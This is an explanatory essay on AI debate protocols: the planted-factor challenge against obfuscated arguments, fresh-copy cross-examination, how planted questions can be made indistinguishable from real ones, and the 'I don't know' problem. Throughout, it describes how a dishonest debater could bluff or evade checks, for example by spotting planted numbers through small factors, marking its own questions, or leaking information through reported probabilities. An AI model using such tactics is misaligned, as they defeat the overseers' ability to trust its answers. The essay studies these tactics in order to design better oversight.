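Barnes and Christiano had already run into this limit. They concluded that if the debaters are restricted to fast computations, one can trust only conclusions in MA, rather than all those in PSPACE. MA is a class of questions where every "yes" has a reasonably short proof that a fast program can check with the help of random numbers. They thought this restriction had caused serious problems in their experiments. In their view, experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step.

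*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) continues work on doubly-efficient methods by studying versions in which a single system convinces the judge without an opponent, and cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could always have an efficient strategy when the full argument is too long to write out. Planted questions and prover-estimator debate are both attempts to give the honest debater such a strategy. In prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of choosing one to dispute.

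## The planted-factor challenge, step by step

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest a way for Bob to show that Alice claims to know answers she doesn't have. Bob picks some primes, multiplies them to make a second number, y, and sees whether Alice is as ready to answer questions about y as about the disputed number, x. Asking her for a factor of x wouldn't help, because she claims that x has none.

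A simpler remedy would be to give Bob more computing time, and a reply in the discussion under the proposal suggests that this would often be enough. If Alice has only given the best answer she has found so far, Bob can usually find a better one with more resources. Factoring is different because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is extremely wide, so Bob could work twice as long as Alice and still have nothing to show the judge.

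### The procedure

For factoring, the modified debate goes like this:

1. Alice writes out her argument about x as a list of claims, each saying that a certain range contains no prime factor of x.
2. Bob chooses between two moves. He can dispute a claim on the list, as in ordinary recursive debate, or he can plant a question.
3. To plant a question, Bob picks two primes, p′ and q′, and multiplies them to get y = p′q′. He then writes a question about y of the same kind as those on Alice's list, such as whether y has a prime factor in a certain range.
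4. A fresh copy of Alice, which has seen nothing of the debate about x, answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
5. If the copy answers "yes" or "no", Bob may move the debate to y. Alice must then defend the copy's answer, and whoever wins the debate about y wins overall.
6. If the copy answers "I don't know", Bob must go back to Alice's list and dispute one of her claims about x.
7. The debate continues on the chosen claim until it reaches a step that the judge can check.

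In the first step, Alice commits to the ranges, and each "no" on her list also implies that she can answer the question. Ordinary recursive debate never tests whether she can, so she isn't penalized for claiming knowledge she lacks when her answer happens to be true.

Bob made y himself, so he has a witness for it and doesn't need to be any better at factoring than Alice. In the formal model, the debaters' own ability returns ⊥ on the planted question, just as it does on the ranges of x. Bob can answer only because he knew the factors before he wrote the question.

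Bob has a choice in step 5 because the copy may be right, in which case he would lose a debate about y. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't say what happens if he declines. Presumably he goes back to Alice's list, as in step 6.

Step 6 protects an honest Alice. If the disputed number were 8623, which is prime, Alice could use a primality test to learn that every range on her list is empty. But her copy might still be unable to say whether a composite number Bob has just made up has a factor between 48 and 70. If "I don't know" lost the debate, Bob could beat an honest Alice this way every time. The rule also gives a dishonest Alice a way out, since her copy can say "I don't know" too.

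Bob can plant one question in each round. The procedure returns to the first step whenever the debate moves to a smaller claim, so he gets another chance at each level.

### Where the fresh copy comes from

The fresh copy grew out of cross-examination, a rule that Barnes and colleagues described in 2020 as a way to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting vague wording. A debater asks a question of at most 200 characters about something its opponent has written. A copy of the opponent, saved when it wrote that text, answers within the same limit. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was later disputed, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

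In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 and that two of them are "between 5 and 10". There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the count of two is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, only 7 qualifies, so the count of two is wrong. A debater who can wait to see which objection is coming can switch between the two meanings. The saved copy has to choose one, and the honest debater then attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning.

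The rule also makes debate more powerful in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle questions in NEXP instead of only those in PSPACE. NEXP is a larger class, in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

People can't be copied, so for human debates Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the relevant statement. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a language model is easy to copy by querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. They use such copies to make a random number that neither debater controls. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one of the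 numbers is random and the copies can't communicate.

The planted-factor challenge changes the original 2020 rule in two ways. First, the copy has seen none of the debate, whereas the copy in the 2020 rule remembers everything up to the statement in question. Second, Bob asks about a different number and compares the answer with his witness. Under the 2020 rule, a debater would compare the answer with something else the opponent had said.

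The second change removes one of the problems Barnes and colleagues saw in their own rule. Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies and being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where a team loses unless both its members make the same move. They thought such a game had no equilibrium and might make training unstable. With a planted question, agreeing with other copies doesn't help, because if y has a factor in the range, a hundred copies that say "no" are all wrong.

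The copy has to be fresh because if Alice remembered the debate, she would see that y was not the number in dispute, and could be cautious about y while remaining bold about x. It also seems sensible for Bob to word his question exactly like a real subclaim in the debate, because even a fresh copy may recognise an unusual question.

Even a well-run cross-examination checks only part of what a debater communicates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater in doubly-efficient debate can slightly shift the probabilities it reports to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter, and still win. Restricting the copy to three possible answers leaves much less room to pass information this way.

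### A debate about 8633

In the debate about 8633, Alice denies that any of four ranges contains a factor, and neither debater can factor the number. If Bob disputes one of her four claims at random, he has a one-in-four chance of finding the false one.

Instead, he plants a question. He picks the primes 61 and 139, multiplies them to get 8479, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether 8479 has a prime factor from 48 to 70. The copy can't factor 8479, just as Alice can't factor 8633. It answers "no", as Alice did for every range on her list.

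Bob moves the debate to 8479, and Alice now has to defend her copy's answer. She splits it into two claims, that there is no factor from 48 to 59 and none from 60 to 70. Bob knows that 61 is a factor, so he disputes the second. She splits that range into 60 to 64 and 65 to 70, and he disputes the first. She now claims that none of the five numbers from 60 to 64 divides 8479. Bob points to 61, the judge divides 8479 by 61 and gets exactly 139, and Bob wins.

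Bob never has to guess, however large y is, because he can see which half contains his factor. He could also end the debate at once by showing the judge the factor. The general procedure uses rounds because most questions don't have an answer that a judge can check in one step.

If the copy had answered "yes", it would have been right, and Bob would have gone back to the four claims about 8633 with his original one-in-four chance. Against a copy that guesses at random, his overall chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 5/8. The gain is larger when the argument is longer. With 100 ranges, Bob's chance rises from at most 2% to about 50%. When Alice makes four subclaims in each of five rounds, it rises from one in 1,024 to slightly over a half.

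Bob wins the debate about 8633 without showing the judge anything about that number. The judge sees only that Alice's copy gave a confident, wrong answer to a question like those on her list. To reject the list for that reason, the judge has to make the coupling assumption, which is that ability on y tracks ability on x.

### Why half the planted questions should have the answer "yes"

In a list of 100 ranges, the true answer to at least 98 of the questions is "no". If Bob's planted questions had the same mix, the test would be very weak. A bluffer that always says "no" would be right 98% of the time, so it would have an 82% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake. Bob would need 684 questions to bring that chance below one in a million.

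He can use a different mix because nobody who lacks the factors can tell whether the planted range contains one, provided that y is too large to factor and the range is too wide to search. If the copy could pick out the questions whose answer is "yes", it would have a method for locating factors, and Alice could use the same method on x.

When Bob tosses a fair coin to choose each planted answer, a copy that says "yes" every time, never, or in some fixed proportion is right half the time on average. If he made every planted answer "yes" instead, the first question would catch a copy that always says "no". But because the copy has no earlier claim about y to defend, a model trained only on such questions could learn to say "yes" whenever a question of this kind arrived without a debate around it.

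Both kinds of question are easy to settle afterwards. If the copy wrongly says "no", Bob shows the factor that lies in the range. If it wrongly says "yes", he shows both factors, and the judge checks that they are prime, multiply to y and lie outside the range. Either way, this reveals the factors of y, so Bob needs a new number for the next question.

### What a run of right answers is worth

A bluffer who always answers "no" to k planted questions, each with an even chance of having the answer "yes", passes them all with probability 2^(−k), the same rate as in the square-root proof. With 20 planted questions, Bob is as likely to catch the bluffer as he would be with 684 from the natural mix. This bound depends on the copy giving a definite answer every time, which the bound for the square-root proof does not.

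To judge a system that passes, the tester also needs to know how often a system with real ability would pass. If such a system is right 99% of the time, it gets ten out of ten with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, while a coin-flipper does so with probability 1/1,024. Ten right answers are therefore about 926 times as likely from a system with real ability as from a coin-flipper.

The tester's confidence should depend on how likely it thought the ability was before the test. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, the tester can now be 99.9% sure that the system can answer such questions. If only one system in a thousand was expected to have the ability, the chance that this one has it is still slightly under a half. If a system gave ten right answers about 617-digit numbers, a sensible tester would first check whether the primes had leaked.

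A wrong answer shifts the odds much more than a right one. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the knower by 1.98 (0.99 divided by 0.5), while each wrong answer divides them by 50. Nine right answers out of ten favour the knower by only about 9 to 1, and eight out of ten favour the coin-flipper by about 11 to 1.

This is a reason to be careful with the rule that one wrong answer can decide the debate. An honest Alice who is 99% accurate has almost a 10% chance of making a mistake in ten questions. She could then lose over a mistake about y even if everything she said about x was true. A tester can avoid most of these losses by asking twenty questions and allowing one mistake. Alice then passes 98.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% if she has to answer all twenty correctly, and a debater who guesses by coin flip passes about once in 50,000 attempts.

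The tester should also fix the number of questions in advance and show the judge every answer. The 2020 rules let a debater ask its question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show, which makes sense when the aim is to catch an opponent contradicting itself. With planted questions, this would let a dishonest Bob keep asking until an honest copy made a mistake. If the copy were 99% accurate, Bob would have a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake in a hundred questions.

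### How the challenge treats a knower, a bluffer and an abstainer

The table compares three versions of Alice, each of which has made definite claims about every range of x. The knower can factor numbers of this size with 99% accuracy. The bluffer can't, but answers anyway. The abstainer can't either, and its fresh copy says so.

| Alice | Answer to a planted question | What Bob can do next | Result of ten planted questions |
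|---|---|---|---|
| Knower | Right 99% of the time | Find a false claim about x, if there is one | All ten right with probability 90.4% |
| Bluffer | Right half the time | Move to y after a wrong answer, and win | All ten right with probability 0.1% |
| Abstainer | "I don't know" | Pick a claim about x, as he would have without the challenge | No right or wrong answers to count |

If Alice can factor numbers of this size, she can still lie about x. But Barnes and colleagues think of the two debaters as copies that know the same things, so Bob can factor them too. He doesn't need a planted question, because he can factor x himself and dispute the range that contains a factor.

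This wouldn't work if Alice knew the factors of x for some special reason, such as having seen them in a document. She would know the answers about x but do no better than a bluffer or an abstainer on y. A planted question measures a general ability, so it can't show that a system lacks one particular fact.

The abstainer makes bold claims about x and modest ones about y, so planted questions don't change Bob's chance of winning. The challenge therefore works against a bluffer only if the bluffer's copy keeps bluffing.

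### The two conditions

Brown-Cohen and Irving name two general requirements for an approach like this. The first is that Bob can generate planted questions, each produced together with a witness that lets him answer it efficiently, even though the debaters' own ability returns ⊥ on it. For factoring, he can do this by multiplying two primes. Without a witness, Bob would know no more about y than about x, so moving the debate to y would achieve nothing.

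The question also has to be hard to answer without the witness. If Bob planted the number 15, a bluffer would find 3 and 5 at once, and its right answer wouldn't show whether it could factor a 617-digit number.

The second condition is that Alice can't distinguish planted questions from the ones that really come up in debates. If Bob doesn't draw his primes from exactly the right distribution, her copy may notice and answer "I don't know". That answer would be true, since the copy can't factor y, and Bob would have to return to the list where Alice is bluffing. Bob therefore has to keep his primes secret and choose them so that y looks like x.

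The two conditions can conflict, because the easiest questions to plant may be ones that Alice can recognise. Brown-Cohen and Irving thought that if Bob could always plant questions that Alice couldn't tell from real ones, he could win even against obfuscated arguments. They hoped to find reasonable assumptions about real questions that would let him plant such questions, but they weren't sure which problems the method would cover.

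Later protocols from this line of work don't need planted questions. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in the subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) again gives Bob two moves. He can dispute a subclaim, or he can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, in which case she loses.

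## Making planted questions that look like the real ones

The planted-factor challenge works only if Alice's copy can neither factor Bob's number nor tell it apart from the disputed one. This depends on how large Bob's secret primes are and how he draws them.

### How large the number has to be

Bob can make a large number with very little computation. About one in 355 odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits (bits) is prime, so he finds two primes after testing around 700 candidates. Their product is about as long as RSA-2048. The table shows how much computation it takes to factor numbers of various lengths, most of them from the RSA challenge, a public list that began in 1991. Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits.

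| Number | Decimal digits | Bits | Cost of factoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 100 | 330 | 85 seconds on one consumer graphics processor (GPU) |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | About 2,700 core-years (2020) |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | About 4,900 GPU-days (September 2026) |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | About 30 GPU-years (September 2026) |
| Any 1,024-bit RSA number | 309 | 1,024 | Estimated at 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years |
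| RSA-2048 | 617 | 2,048 | Estimated at ten billion times the cost of RSA-260 |

The factors of a 100-digit number won't stay secret if the system under test can run code. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a GPU factoring program, takes the 85 seconds shown in the table on a gaming graphics card.

RSA-250 held the factoring record for six years. According to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, factoring it took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the start-up Cognition factored RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* describes how he used AI coding agents to help move the best known method, the general number field sieve, onto GPUs. He estimated the cost at $414,000. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896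 in ten days that same month, after the company's model Claude helped him adapt the same open-source software. Both men made a known method cheaper to run, and neither claimed to have found a better algorithm.

This method is still far from being able to factor RSA-2048. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that doing so would take about ten billion times as much work as RSA-260, or more than a hundred billion GPU-years at Lu's rate. A 1,024-bit number has a much smaller margin of safety. The estimate in the table comes from Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Weis thinks that anyone with a large data centre is getting closer to factoring such numbers.

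AI agents at Google DeepMind have also found a way to factor many numbers of the same length together with less computation. A Russian news report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), says that the method cuts the average computation for each further 1,024-bit number thirtyfold compared with earlier techniques. If a tester plants many numbers of the same length, a system could therefore share part of the work between them.

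Some advances against RSA don't help a debater. Хакер's article is mainly about an attack that forges digital signatures, which needs repeated access to a device that applies the secret key. The attacker never learns p or q, so the attack wouldn't show Alice where a factor lies.

A theoretical result from November 2026 is also less threatening than it sounds. Cogentic, a system of AI agents at Google, produced a claimed proof that a certain method always factors numbers within a new time limit. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) gives the limit as L_N[1/3, 105], compared with L_N[1/2, 1] for the best earlier proof, from 1992. Ignoring smaller terms, L_N[a, c] is e raised to the power c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 − a). The new limit is eventually lower because its a is smaller, but its c of 105 delays this until N has about 18 trillion digits. For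 a 617-digit number, the old formula gives roughly 10^44 steps and the new one roughly 10^1,921, which is far worse than trial division. According to Леви, in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, nobody had independently checked the proof.

The news of December 2026 is harder to assess. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Officials said that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not publish the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advising people to assume that anything using RSA was affected. It is unclear whether the discoveries include a faster way to factor, though unconfirmed rumours that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048 circulated at the time. Anyone testing an unreleased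 model from one of these companies should therefore consider that it may be able to use a factoring method that isn't public.

In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could factor RSA-2048 in under a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million. Existing machines are far from this, and Cook remarks that they cannot yet factor 21 without cheating. The requirement may keep falling, since Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026) describes AI agents that cut the estimated resources needed for several other quantum calculations by factors of 2.49 to 290.

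For now, a 617-digit number seems sensible, provided the disputed number is that long too. The tester can check this choice by asking a fresh copy of the AI to factor a few numbers of that size, with the same tools and time it would have in the debate. If it succeeds, the numbers are too small to expose a bluff.

### A guessing game that defines "indistinguishable"

Cryptographers define indistinguishability with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin, then draws a real question if it lands heads and a planted question if it lands tails. A program sees only the question and has to say which kind it is. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

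advantage = P(it says "planted" when the question is planted) − P(it says "planted" when the question is real)

A program that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. With a fair coin, a program is right with probability 1/2 plus half its advantage. The two kinds of question are indistinguishable if no program that runs in feasible time has more than a negligible advantage.

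The definition limits how selectively a debater can bluff. Suppose a fresh copy of Alice would bluff on 90% of real questions, and no feasible program has an advantage above 1%. The copy must then bluff on at least 89% of planted questions. If it bluffed on fewer, a program could run the copy, label a question "planted" whenever the copy didn't bluff, and get an advantage above 1%. This argument works only if both kinds of question reach the copy in the same form. A difference in wording or surrounding text can reveal which questions are planted, however well Bob chose the number.

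The definition also allows the two kinds of question to differ, as long as nobody can detect the difference in practice. This is why Bob can still make half his planted answers "yes".

### How small factors give a planted number away

Suppose the disputes that come up in debates are about random odd numbers with 617 digits, and Bob plants products of two primes with about 308 digits each. Both kinds of number are the same length and, with rare exceptions, both are too hard to factor completely. But a third of all odd numbers are divisible by 3, a fifth of the rest by 5, a seventh of what then remains by 7, and so on. The proportion with no prime factor below 1,000 is

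(1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/7) × … × (1 − 1/997) ≈ 0.16.

About 84% of random odd numbers therefore have a prime factor below 1,000, but none of Bob's numbers do. The same pattern appears even with a number as small as 8633. Its smallest prime factor is 89, while the nearby odd numbers 8631 and 8637 are divisible by 3 and 8635 is divisible by 5.

There are 167 odd primes below 1,000, and a computer can divide a number by all of them in a fraction of a second. If Alice's copy calls a number planted whenever none of them divides it, it will be right about every planted number and about 84% of the real ones, an advantage of 0.84. It can then say "I don't know" whenever it finds no small factor, and bluff otherwise. Bob would never catch it, even though it would bluff on 84% of real numbers. Finding a small factor does not settle those disputes, because the number left after dividing it out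 is usually still too hard to factor.

Bob needs planted numbers with the same mix of small and large factors as the real ones. He can't draw a random number and factor it, so he has to produce the number and its factors together. In 2003, Adam Kalai published a simple way to do this:

1. Choose a limit, such as 100, and draw a random whole number from 1 to the limit.
2. Draw another from 1 to the number just drawn, and continue until a 1 comes up.
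3. Keep the primes in the sequence, including repeats, and multiply them.
4. If the product is above the limit, start again. Otherwise, accept it with probability equal to the product divided by the limit, and start again if it is rejected.

If Bob draws 62, 23, 9, 3 and 1, the primes are 23 and 3. Their product is 69, so he accepts it with probability 69%. This procedure produces every number up to the limit equally often, and Bob always knows the factors. For 617-digit numbers, he should expect to make about 2,500 attempts per accepted number, and he then throws away the even ones. Some of the results will be easy to factor, as are some of the real numbers.

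If the disputed number is itself the product of two large primes, Bob should draw his own primes the same way its maker did. Otherwise, one number may be easier to factor than the other. Fermat's method, for example, works quickly when the two primes are close together. The first square above 8633 is 93², or 8649, which exceeds it by 16, or 4². So 8633 = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97, and the method finds the factors in one step. It takes eight steps on 8479, the number Bob planted in the debate about 8633, because the factors 61 and 139 are further apart. A copy that tried only one step could therefore factor the real number but not the planted one. With large primes drawn independently at random, the gap is almost always so wide that the method fails on both numbers.

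Bob also has to choose the range in his question carefully, because if ranges containing a factor tended to be wider or lower than the others, a copy could learn to answer from the range alone. It seems safest to pick a range by the rule Alice used for her list, toss a coin to decide whether the answer will be "yes" or "no", and then draw primes until they give that answer. With 100 ranges, each about equally likely to contain the smaller prime, a "yes" takes about 100 draws. He should use new primes every time, because anyone who has two numbers that share a prime factor can find it with Euclid's algorithm.

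### A puzzle that is easy to check but impossible to plant

Bob can plant factoring questions because he starts with the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a simple counterexample showing that this is not possible for every problem with a checkable answer. The counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function h, which scrambles a 2n-bit string into an n-bit string so thoroughly that nobody can find an input with a given output much faster than by trial and error.

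The puzzle is a proof of work, similar to those that Bitcoin miners solve. Given a random string x of n bits, the solver has to find a witness w of n bits such that

h(x, w) = 0ⁿ,

where 0ⁿ is a string of n zeros. Checking a proposed w takes one calculation of h. Finding one takes about 2^n attempts, which is around a million for n = 20 and hopeless for n = 256.

To plant such a puzzle, Bob would need a pair (x, w) that satisfies the equation, with x as random as in the real puzzles. Whichever he picks first, he has to search for the other, which is as hard as solving a real puzzle. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that finding even one such pair is hard, whether or not its x looks random. Bob could use a small n to make the search feasible, but then Alice's copy could do it too. He needs a shortcut that the copy doesn't have, and a good hash function doesn't provide one.

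A small change to the puzzle makes planting easy. In the second version, the solver receives two random strings, x and y, and has to find w such that

h(x, w) = y.

Bob now picks x and w at random and sets y = h(x, w). This takes one calculation, and nobody without w can feasibly tell his pairs (x, y) from random ones.

The two kinds of pair still differ, because Bob's puzzles always have a solution, while a random x and y have about a 37% chance of having no w that works. (There are 2^n possible witnesses, and each gives the right output with probability 1/2^n, so the chance that all fail is about 1/e.) A program with unlimited time could use this difference to identify many of the real puzzles, but a debater with limited computing power cannot, so the planted puzzles meet the definition.

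Factoring resembles the second puzzle because Bob chooses the primes and accepts whatever product they give. If someone required the product to be a particular 617-digit number, he would have to search for the primes.

### Hiding a solution in a formula or a network

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions two other families of problems that give Bob this freedom. One is k-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. In 3-SAT each clause has three parts, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one must hold. Bob picks the values first and then writes clauses that fit. For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, depending on which he negates. Only one of the eight fails under his secret values, so he picks at random from the other seven.

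This obvious method makes the secret values more common than their opposites. For each variable, four of the seven clauses contain its secret value and three contain the opposite. If A appears in 700 clauses, about 400 will contain the value Bob secretly chose for it. In a random formula the number would be about 350, rarely differing by more than 30. A copy that counts how often each value appears can recognise the planted formula, and can probably solve most of it by taking the more common value of each variable.

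Bob can remove the imbalance by using equal numbers of clauses in which exactly one of the three parts holds and clauses in which exactly two hold. Each variable then appears about equally often in both forms. But for any two parts of a clause, exactly one holds two-thirds of the time instead of half, and a program that compares pairs of variables could look for that.

The other family asks whether a network contains a clique, which is a group of points that all have links to one another. Bob takes a random network, secretly picks a group and adds every missing link inside it. Suppose there are 1,000 points and each pair has a link with probability 1/2. The largest natural clique then has about 15 points. If Bob hides a clique of 100, each member gains about 50 links. The normal variation between points is about 16 links, so the members stand out. With a hidden clique of 20, each member gains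 only nine or ten links, and simple counting no longer finds them. (A computer can search a network of this size thoroughly, so a real test would need a larger one.)

In both families, then, being able to plant a solution does not guarantee that the resulting question looks natural. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the general problem using a checking program M. If the real questions have the form "given x and y, find w such that M(x, w) = y", Bob can always choose x and w and calculate y. But nobody has a general rule for choosing x and w so that the pairs (x, y) are indistinguishable from the real ones.

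### A general condition that asks too much

One might look for a condition on the real questions that always makes planting possible. Brown-Cohen and Irving tried this for questions of the form "given x and M, is there a w such that M(x, w) = 1?" Let ¬M be the opposite checker, which accepts whatever M rejects. They considered requiring that

P(x, M) < poly(n) × P(x, ¬M).

Here P is the probability that a question comes up in debates, and poly(n) is a factor that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length n. Any question that comes up must also come up with the opposite checker, and not vastly less often.

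Under this condition, planting would be simple. Bob draws a real question and picks any w. If M accepts w, he asks the question unchanged. If M rejects w, he replaces M with ¬M before asking it. Either way, w is a witness for the question he asks. His questions will not come up exactly as often as the real ones, but the frequencies differ by at most a polynomial factor, which he can correct for by discarding some of his questions.

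The opposite checker can turn an easy question into a very hard one. Suppose the question is whether a road network has a route from s to t that uses at most k roads and visits no junction twice. Route planners answer this quickly by finding the shortest route. With the opposite checker, the question becomes whether there is a route from s to t that uses more than k roads and visits no junction twice. If the network has n junctions and k is n − 2, the route has to pass through every junction exactly once. Nobody has a fast method for finding long routes in general. The problem is NP-hard, which means that such a method would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

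(The opposite checker does not simply swap "yes" and "no". A network can easily have both a short route and a long one.)

Debaters who argued only about short routes would violate the condition, even though they could answer every question put to them. To satisfy it, they would also have to face long-route questions, which no debater with limited computing power could be expected to answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore rejected the condition as unreasonable.

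### Law, science and code

A tester can write down the procedure that produced the real numbers for factoring and imitate it, but nobody can do this for the disputes a supervisor would want settled. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that debate protocols might use the natural distribution of problems, such as the one in a model's training data, but they do not say how. Even if a tester could sample from that distribution, most of the questions would lack witnesses.

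Code seems the most promising case, because a programmer can insert a known bug into a working program and ask a fresh copy of the AI whether the program has a bug. The bug's location is the witness. A tester could similarly hide a phrase granting someone enormous power in a draft bill. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* recalls that Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, gave himself such power through a few phrases in laws he drafted, and that legislators passed them without realising what the phrases did.

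Questions with the answer "no" are much harder to plant, because there is no counterpart to a complete list of prime factors. A bill or, in most cases, a program may still contain a flaw that nobody has found. If Bob can only be sure of the "yes" cases, a copy that reports a problem in every document will pass. Programs with a mathematical proof of correctness are an exception, but they are rare and probably easy to recognise. Planted bugs may also look different from real ones. A bug that someone adds in an afternoon usually sits in one place, while the hardest real bugs to find often involve several parts of a program that each work properly alone.

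Many scientific questions are like the puzzle with the fixed target. If the dispute is over whether a particular drug will damage patients' livers, a tester can't choose the answer first and then work out a drug to match, because the drug is already given. One alternative is to use real questions to which a laboratory has an unpublished answer. These questions don't have to be forged, and the experimental result serves as the witness. But this method covers only questions that an experiment could settle in a reasonable time, and a system could do well on those while bluffing about harm that takes ten years to appear.

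A tester can at least measure how well planted questions blend in. The simplest way is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, then try it on a fairly large sample of new ones. If the classifier is given 1,000 questions, half of them planted, and labels 520 correctly, the result is compatible with guessing and also with an advantage of 10%. Estimating the accuracy to within one percentage point takes nearly 10,000 questions. Even if the classifier fails, that shows only that one program could not find a difference. The definition covers every feasible program, including the model under test. That model may well be better than the classifier at spotting planted questions, and language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

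Ordinary disputes may need planted questions less often than factoring does. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread its likely error over many steps. That is easy with ranges of numbers but may often be hard elsewhere. For example, someone who made up the meaning of a foreign-language text might soon contradict themselves, and an opponent could attack the contradiction directly. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked readers for an example of the opposite case, a problem that naturally breaks down into hard subproblems that nobody can plant.

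## When the model answers "I don't know"

The planted-factor challenge catches a copy that bluffs about Bob's number, y. But if the copy truthfully answers "I don't know", Alice loses nothing, and Bob must again guess which of her claims about the disputed number, x, is false.

A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. The same reader pointed out that even a fresh copy would detect that it lacks the factors of y, so it might behave differently from an Alice who has the factors of x.

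Penalising the answer "I don't know" can punish a debater for being honest. If Alice has read the factors of x in a document, she can tell the judge the truth about every range, but her honest copy still has to answer "I don't know" about y, just as a bluffer's copy might.

Irving replied, in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, that repeated "I don't know" answers could count as evidence against Alice, but only with a coupling argument showing that the difficulty of the planted problems is related to that of the disputed one. He said he and his colleagues did not know how to formalise such an assumption in a plausibly useful way, so they could not make this protocol work. He mentioned a different protocol with better properties, presumably the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a year later.

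### What the coupling assumption has to connect

It helps to separate three rates:

1. How often Alice gives definite answers about x in the debate.
2. How often a fresh copy would give definite answers to the same questions about x, outside the debate.
3. How often a fresh copy gives definite answers to planted questions about y.

If planted questions are indistinguishable from real ones, the second and third rates must be nearly equal. The first rate can still differ from the second because Alice, unlike the copy, has a position to defend in the debate and may lose if she admits that she is guessing.

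This suggests asking fresh copies about x as well. Suppose no feasible program can tell the two kinds of question apart with an advantage above 1%, and the copy abstains on every planted question. Then the copy can give definite answers to at most about 1% of real questions. If Bob asks copies about the 100 ranges on Alice's list, he should typically get "I don't know" about 99 times where Alice wrote "no". The judge can see that conflict without knowing anything about the factors. If the copies learn to avoid the conflict by saying "no" about x, they will also say "no" about y, and Bob's witness will prove them wrong half the time.

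Honest debaters do fairly well here. If the disputed number is the prime 8623, Alice's copies can run the same primality test and answer "no" for every range. If the number is composite and she memorised its factors in training, her copies did too. If she read the factors in a document, the tester has to give the copies that document without the debate transcript. If she found them after a week of computation, the copies need a week too, or her notes.

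One weakness is that Alice writes the real questions herself, so she can mark them. For example, she could choose range limits that end in the same three digits as x, and her copies could bluff only when they saw a match. Bob can break this code by reusing her ranges with a new number, but he might miss a subtler mark. A model may also be more cautious in ordinary conversation than in a debate that demands a commitment, in which case an honest Alice would disagree with her own copies.

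Nobody has proved the link Irving wanted, even for factoring. Rabin's theorem covers only challenges about the same number. Nobody knows a similar way to reduce factoring one given number to factoring random others, so someone might have an excellent method for x that fails on almost every y.

When Alice claims that x is prime, Bob can avoid the second number by sending her a square-root challenge modulo x. Suppose he squares 100 and sends her the remainder. Modulo the prime 8623, the remainder is 1377, and Rabin's formula quickly gives Alice a root, either 100 or 8523. Modulo the composite 8633, the remainder is 1367, and she can't find a root unless she can factor the number. The judge can fairly count "I don't know" against her, because she could answer if x were prime. The judge could also settle this dispute with a Miller–Rabin test, so the example is mainly useful for showing that penalising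 "I don't know" is safe when an honest debater in the same position would certainly have known the answer.

### How much twenty don't-know answers prove

Suppose Alice gives definite answers to all 100 questions in the debate, but her copies answer none of 20 planted questions. If she could answer 90% of such questions, and her copies answered whenever they could, the chance of 20 don't-know answers would be 0.1^20, or 10^(−20). Even if she could answer just 14%, this would happen only about one time in twenty. So it looks as if she knew the answers to at most about 14 of the 100 debate questions.

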